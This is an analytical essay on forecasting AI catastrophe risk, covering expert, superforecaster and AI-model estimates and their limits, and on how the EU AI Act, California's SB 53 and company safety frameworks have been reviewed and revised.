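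Forecasters gave much higher probabilities to smaller harms. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters put the chance slightly higher, at 70%, and the public put it at 35%. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still expect AI to do a great deal of damage.

Any estimate has to come with its definition of "catastrophe". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a June 2026 study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. In that study, a catastrophe meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. The panel's 0.3% by 2030 is the probability of AI killing 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, so it doesn't contradict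 the study's higher figure.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

The tournament's organisers also asked participants to predict one another's answers, hoping they would need to understand the opposing arguments to do well.

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the people who best understand both sides of the debate may be the least worried.

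A simpler explanation is that people often assume others think much as they do. The typical superforecaster gave extinction a 1% chance, so a participant who believed 1% and guessed that others agreed would have been right about the superforecasters, while one who believed 30% would probably have guessed too high. This would produce the same pattern even if neither understood anyone else's arguments. Researchers could test for this by checking whether, among people with similar views, those who are better at predicting what others think are also better at forecasting events.

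### Conditional questions

Another method is to ask forecasters how a risk would change if an earlier, observable event occurred. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over 25 years, these yearly risks compound to about 7% and 31%.

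A government could use such an estimate to choose the tripwire capabilities for an if-then commitment. The experts' answers show how important they think the capability is, which a single overall estimate would not show.

Conditional estimates can expose inconsistent beliefs too. If the panel's slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, an overall risk of 2% by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. An expert who gave rapid progress a 60% chance would have to change one of her figures. (This is only a rough check on the panel as a whole, since progress could also fall between the two scenarios and medians don't combine as neatly as one person's estimates.)

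But the most important forecast, the yearly risk of an epidemic, remains almost impossible to score. Even after the AI ability arrives, the chance of ten years without an epidemic would be 86% if the yearly risk were 1.5% and 97% if it were still 0.3%, so ten such years would hardly help anyone decide between the two estimates.

A conditional estimate may also reflect correlation rather than cause and effect. The panel's experts may give a higher risk under rapid AI progress partly because they associate rapid progress with rivalry between governments. If that rivalry continued, slowing AI down might reduce the risk by less than the table suggests.

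### Asking AI models

AI models can answer thousands of these questions, and researchers have started to collect their forecasts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compares the answers of 241 models with those 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question in 2023. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The models' median was 10%, and nine in ten of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' median was 5%, but their answers varied more, with nine in ten between 0% and 70%.

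The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. They were trained on many of the same texts, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Answers from 241 models are therefore much weaker evidence than answers from 241 people with independent knowledge. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. This could be because they assess the danger better, or because their answers reflect more of what worried people have written.

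In September 2026 the institute launched a more careful version, the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Each week, four leading models search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation and their main sources, and the dashboard displays the median (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The first published figures, from 10 September, use the same 10%-of-humanity threshold as the expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

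| AI-caused catastrophe | AI models | Panel experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

These figures imply a yearly risk that starts at about 0.01%, averages 0.29% from 2031 to 2050, and then falls to about 0.14%. The models' forecasts therefore put the most dangerous period before 2050, and extrapolating this year's risk to the whole century would badly understate the total risk they forecast.

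The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a much narrower range than that of the worried and skeptical people in the adversarial collaboration. The models also forecast how capable the best AI system would be six months later. When a model assumed a result in the top quarter of its own expected range, its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42.

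### How good AI models are at short-range forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as superforecasters. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On questions generated from economic and other data series, 17 systems ranked above their median in early results.

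The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast only once, largely alone. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

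Another objection is that a system can match superforecasters partly by learning when to leave a good estimate unchanged. On market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, and repeating it is a strong strategy. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they received, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Knowing when to keep the price is a useful skill, but there is no well-tested price for an AI catastrophe in 2050 that a model could copy.

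Letting models search the web also creates problems, which matter more when evidence is scarce. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news improved their forecasts on some subjects but worsened them on others, where the models gave too much weight to rumours or the latest events. The risk dashboard's models could also find the expert panel's published estimates and adjust their forecasts towards them, so the two sets of figures may not be independent.

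### Whether that skill carries over

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 AI models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop. They asked each model for a middle estimate and a range of possible values.

The first test used a computer strategy game in which rival empires grow, fight and collapse. At the shortest horizon, more capable models made better forecasts, with a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At the longest horizon, the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse. They detected growth better, but they also forecast that it would continue, and their highest estimates were far above what happened.

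The researchers then checked whether accelerating growth was responsible. More capable models again did worse in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a health measure stopped them, but did better when the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop. The pattern also appeared in real data, including 1,339 measles outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962, which the researchers hadn't selected for dramatic endings. More capable models forecast measles cases better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead.

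Yes-or-no questions hid the problem. Suppose the question is whether weekly cases will exceed 1,000, and the true number is 500. One model predicts 2,000 cases and another predicts two million. If both give "yes" a 90% chance, both get a Brier score of 0.81, even though the second prediction is a thousand times higher. More capable models did better on the strategy game's yes-or-no questions, but their forecasts of the actual quantities got worse at long horizons. Most tests of AI forecasting, including the institute's own, use yes-or-no questions.

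Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. When given the country and date, more capable models became better at forecasting Covid-19 cases, and adding one sentence that identified the numbers as infectious disease data removed most of the effect for measles. Context did not help with hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crises when asked. When forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation but still extrapolated the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

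AI progress is also a case of accelerating growth that might stop, so a model that makes the same mistake about AI would predict too much capability by 2050 and could overestimate the danger. However, the risk dashboard uses newer models, which are told what they are forecasting and do their own research. Human forecasters have recently expected too little progress, so a model that extrapolates the trend might correct their error for a while. The experiments are a good reason not to assume that skill on short questions carries over, but they don't show that 6% is too high.

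The dashboard's record won't soon show whether its forecasts of catastrophe can be trusted. If the true risk of an AI catastrophe over the next 12 months were 1%, a hundred times the models' estimate, there would still be a 99% chance that none occurred. The models also forecast smaller harms, including AI-related incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and researchers could add questions about incidents small enough to happen every year. The results on those added questions would show within a few years whether the models overestimate or underestimate harm from AI at that scale.

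## Whether scanning and review have kept pace with AI

Researchers can evaluate an old horizon scan by checking which of its warnings mattered, although they can't give it a Brier score. Sutherland and colleagues did this in *Ten Years On* (2019) for their first conservation scan, from 2009. Five of its 15 topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects within a decade. Six had moderate effects, one had a small effect and three had not emerged.

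That is a respectable result for topics the panel chose because few people knew about them. But the people who ran the scan also graded it, and they reported no comparison with other topics. The obvious comparison is with the topics the panel rejected, which were 73 of 88 in the scan for 2026. If most of the rejected topics from 2009 had also become important, the panel would have shown little skill at choosing. The review also leaves out developments the scan missed, as do the studies of old technology forecasts.

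### Health scans and their false alarms

Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, evaluated Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre as if it were a medical test, counting misses as well as hits. The centre had predicted which new health technologies would have an impact, and three to five years later experts judged which ones had.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
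| Share of important technologies that the centre had predicted | 71% |
| Share of unimportant technologies that it had dismissed | 73% |
| Share of its predictions that came true | 14% |
| Share of its dismissals that proved right | 98% |

These percentages and their margins of error fit a sample of about 120 technologies, seven of which became important. On those numbers, the centre picked out five of the seven, along with about 30 that came to little. As with Finley's tornadoes, someone who dismissed everything would have been right more often, 94% of the time against the centre's 73%. But the centre's judgement was still informative, because a technology it picked had a 14% chance of becoming important, compared with 2% for one it dismissed. Choosing 35 technologies at random would catch at least five of the seven only about one time in fifty.

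Thirty false alarms do little harm if each leads only to a short briefing, but they would do far more if each led to a restriction. A scan this accurate is therefore better suited to deciding what to study than what to ban. Simpson and colleagues add that an early warning can itself reduce a technology's impact, since the main purpose of such systems is to help control adoption. A warning that reduced the impact it predicted could then count as a false alarm.

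Later evaluations have mostly measured whether anyone used the results. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) followed 693 medicines that horizon scanners in England reported to NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments to fund. NICE accepted 94% of them for consideration. By November 2021 it had published guidance on 70 and had suspended or dropped 137, mostly because the company withdrew its application or sent no evidence. It had sent another 27 back, usually because the scanners had reported them too early.

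Spain's scanners identified 338 new devices, tests and other technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of their main sources, *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro et al., 2025) found that 31% later received a full assessment, and that the scanners had identified all of those technologies three years before they were assessed. It does not report how many important technologies the scanners missed. Doos (2016) reviewed 15 studies that forecast health technology 3 to 20 years ahead and concluded that researchers still needed to find out whether the predictions were accurate.

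Medicine is also an easier field to scan than AI. A new drug has to pass clinical trials, which appear in public registries, and companies enter their plans in a database that Britain's scanners can read. The English scanners can therefore look three to five years ahead at medicines that already exist, though a fifth of the medicines they report still stall. AI developers can keep a model secret until they release it, and OpenAI needed no regulator's approval to offer ChatGPT to the public.

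### Reviews that arrive late

The European Court of Auditors examined whether EU officials carry out the reviews that EU laws require. Its report *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) covers four departments of the European Commission. Of 34 laws passed in their fields between July 2014 and the end of 2016, 32 contained a review clause.

The Commission missed the deadline set in the clause for 69 of 85 reviews. The average delay was just over a year, and just over 16 months for full evaluations. The Commission sent 77 reports to legislators. Within six months, the European Parliament had reacted to 17 of them and the Council, which represents national governments, had reacted to 27. The auditors acknowledge that legislators may have used some of the others later.

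A correct and timely review can also have no effect. In November 2013 the Commission reported that its emissions tests for cars might not reflect real driving. Its impact assessment for a new law on vehicle emissions, published two months later, did not take this into account. "Dieselgate", the scandal over cars that cheated in such tests, broke in September 2015.

The EU's system is better than most. Of 32 countries in a background study for the auditors, only 14 had clear responsibilities and guidelines for reviewing their laws. The slowness is also partly deliberate, because the Commission's guidelines say that an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data. That is sensible for noise limits or food labels, but an AI capability that doubles every six months would grow 64-fold in three years.

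### How chatbots got into the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated systems according to their purpose, which suited chatbots badly. National governments had started to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out. The Council agreed its position a week after ChatGPT's release, including some provisions on general-purpose AI but leaving most of the detail for later. The Parliament proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final rules that December. The duties took effect in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

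Legislators could make this change because they hadn't finished the law, not because a scheduled review prompted it. The Act took just over three years to pass, and the slow pace helped. If it had taken 18 months, it would have passed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators would have had to reopen it to make the change.

Under the final EU AI Act, developers who use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model face extra duties, such as testing it for serious risks, unless they can show that it isn't among the most capable. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, though the Parliament or the Council can object.

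Updating the compute threshold can't solve the whole problem. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates by Epoch AI that the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for the same performance to a third each year. Over two years, the largest training runs would grow 16- to 25-fold, and a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need only about 10²⁴. A threshold left unchanged for that long would cover many models no longer near the frontier and miss new ones as capable as those it was meant to catch. Raising it would exclude the outdated models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. The Commission can partly address this by designating a model on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

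As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Broader evaluations are due every four years, with the first on the law as a whole due in August 2029, five years after it entered into force. If the Commission is 16 months late, as it was on average with the evaluations the auditors examined, that evaluation will arrive in December 2030.

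### The 2026 amendment

Legislators changed the Act long before that evaluation was due. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law-firm alert, reports that legislators split off the part on AI and fast-tracked it because most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The AI amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before those duties were due to start.

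Amending the Act took just over eight months, although the Centre for Future Generations had expected it to be "difficult to amend". The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027. That is 16 months later than planned and six years and eight months after the Commission first proposed them. For AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

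The amendment, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. Companies could not easily comply with the rules before the technical details were written. The delay is evidence of how slowly officials and standards bodies were working, but not of whether high-risk AI had become safer or more dangerous.

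The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates that legislators eventually chose. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties could have started sooner, but the Commission would have controlled when to give that confirmation. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027 as in 2026.

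Political pressure also played a part. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that talk of "burden reduction" and European competitiveness surrounded the amendment. She concludes that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies complain the EU's wider deregulation drive is too slow, while digital-rights groups complain it goes too far. The missing standards made some response necessary, but political pressure helps explain why legislators also weakened a duty that didn't depend on those standards. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to support them in learning about it.

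The same amendment tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI "nudification" apps, which produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The yearly duty to review the banned uses may have contributed to the ban by giving the Parliament and the Council a reason to reopen the list, but events seem to have mattered more. The Parliament and the Council mention the duty, then justify the ban by citing the "widespread use" of these systems and an "urgent need" to prohibit them. Better scanning would probably not have helped much. ODNI and the Commission had both noticed synthetic images by 2021, but the ban came only after many people were using them to abuse others.

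One part of the ban should stay current longer than a numerical threshold would. A developer must have safeguards if people could foreseeably and repeatedly use its system to produce such images, even if the system isn't intended for that. The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the standard rises as filters improve, without a new law or a review. However, this gives developers less certainty, because the law doesn't specify exactly which filter to install.

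### Yearly reviews and interim updates

California reviews its definitions on a shorter cycle. SB 53, a state law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions, and the legislature would have to pass any change. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so there is no record to judge yet.

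The *International AI Safety Report* has moved faster than either government. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Its writers also issued two short updates, in October and November 2025, because they thought the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

Even at that pace, a ministry that relied on the February report would have been out of date within three months, if the report's figure for programming tasks measures the same thing as METR's benchmark. That figure was half an hour, and by 20 April 2026 the record on the benchmark was three times as long. The scientists can publish quickly partly because their report isn't binding. They don't have to consult every affected company or win a vote, and no government has to respond.

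### Company safety frameworks

Companies can revise their own safety frameworks more easily than governments can revise laws, and the frameworks can take effect sooner. The trigger in Anthropic's policy worked as intended at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would substantially help people trying to make weapons such as biological ones, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required in that case. The safeguards were in place at release, before any known harm, which is not true of safeguards under any law discussed here. However, Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. Because it acted as a precaution, nobody knows whether the safeguards prevented any harm.

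Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally is harder to judge. Defenders accept the company's argument about competitors, but critics can answer that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Defenders could reply that in 2023 the company could still hope that rivals or governments would adopt similar rules, and that by 2026 it had learned how few would.

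Both readings fit the rewrite, but Anthropic's later behaviour might help show which is right. If rivals or governments accepted a binding pause rule, a company that had dropped its promise only because of competition should be willing to restore it.

Mengesha discusses a related provision, under which Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without similar safeguards. He considers this the kind of open, conditional rule that companies should write, but calls it a relaxation that does nothing to improve the response to harm. The relaxation could also spread, because if three companies have such a clause, one that skips its safeguards can allow the other two to lower theirs.

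Mengesha cites climate cooperation experiments that help explain why voluntary limits are fragile. Participants had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe, but when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold lay, cooperation collapsed. This happened even among people who wanted it to succeed, because each expected the others to hold back their contributions. AI developers also don't know where their dangerous thresholds lie.

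The frameworks also cover only the dangers that their authors listed. Mengesha finds no clear triggers in them for psychological harm to vulnerable people who use chatbots for long periods, or for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems.

SB 53 now requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A company can still weaken its framework, but the law makes it harder to do so without the public noticing.

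### Good design or luck

Events, deadlines and competition explain most of the changes better than scheduled review does.

| Change | Main cause | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT, while the Act was still a draft | Tighter |
| Postponed EU duties for high-risk AI | Late standards and political pressure | Looser |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Widespread abuse | Tighter |
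| Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | A trigger based on capability tests | Tighter |
| End of Anthropic's pause commitment | Competition | Looser |

Only the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 clearly came before the problem they addressed. The EU's duties for general-purpose models came after hundreds of millions of people had started using chatbots, but before the worst harms legislators had in mind. The nudification ban came too late for people already abused by users of the apps. The EU's four-yearly evaluations and California's yearly recommendations are not yet due, so it is too early to judge them.

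Chance helped the EU adopt both of its tighter rules. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they could add the nudification ban to an amendment that had to pass before August 2026 for a different reason. If a harm became obvious in 2030 with no bill under way, a rule against it might take much longer. But legislators had also required a yearly review of the banned uses, which made it easier to justify adding one.

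A fair test would compare similar rules with and without a given tool. The auditors' sample doesn't allow this for review clauses, because only two of its 34 laws lacked one. California and the EU will offer a rough comparison by about 2030, when researchers could measure how long each left its computing threshold unchanged after the threshold stopped identifying the most capable models. But the two governments differ in much more than how often they review their rules, and a single pair of cases could easily mislead.

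If events drive most revisions, governments also need to hear about those events. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% (seven at most) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Aviation regulators learn from near misses before anyone dies. Without similar reports for AI, a government may learn of a new kind of failure only after it has hurt enough people to make the news.
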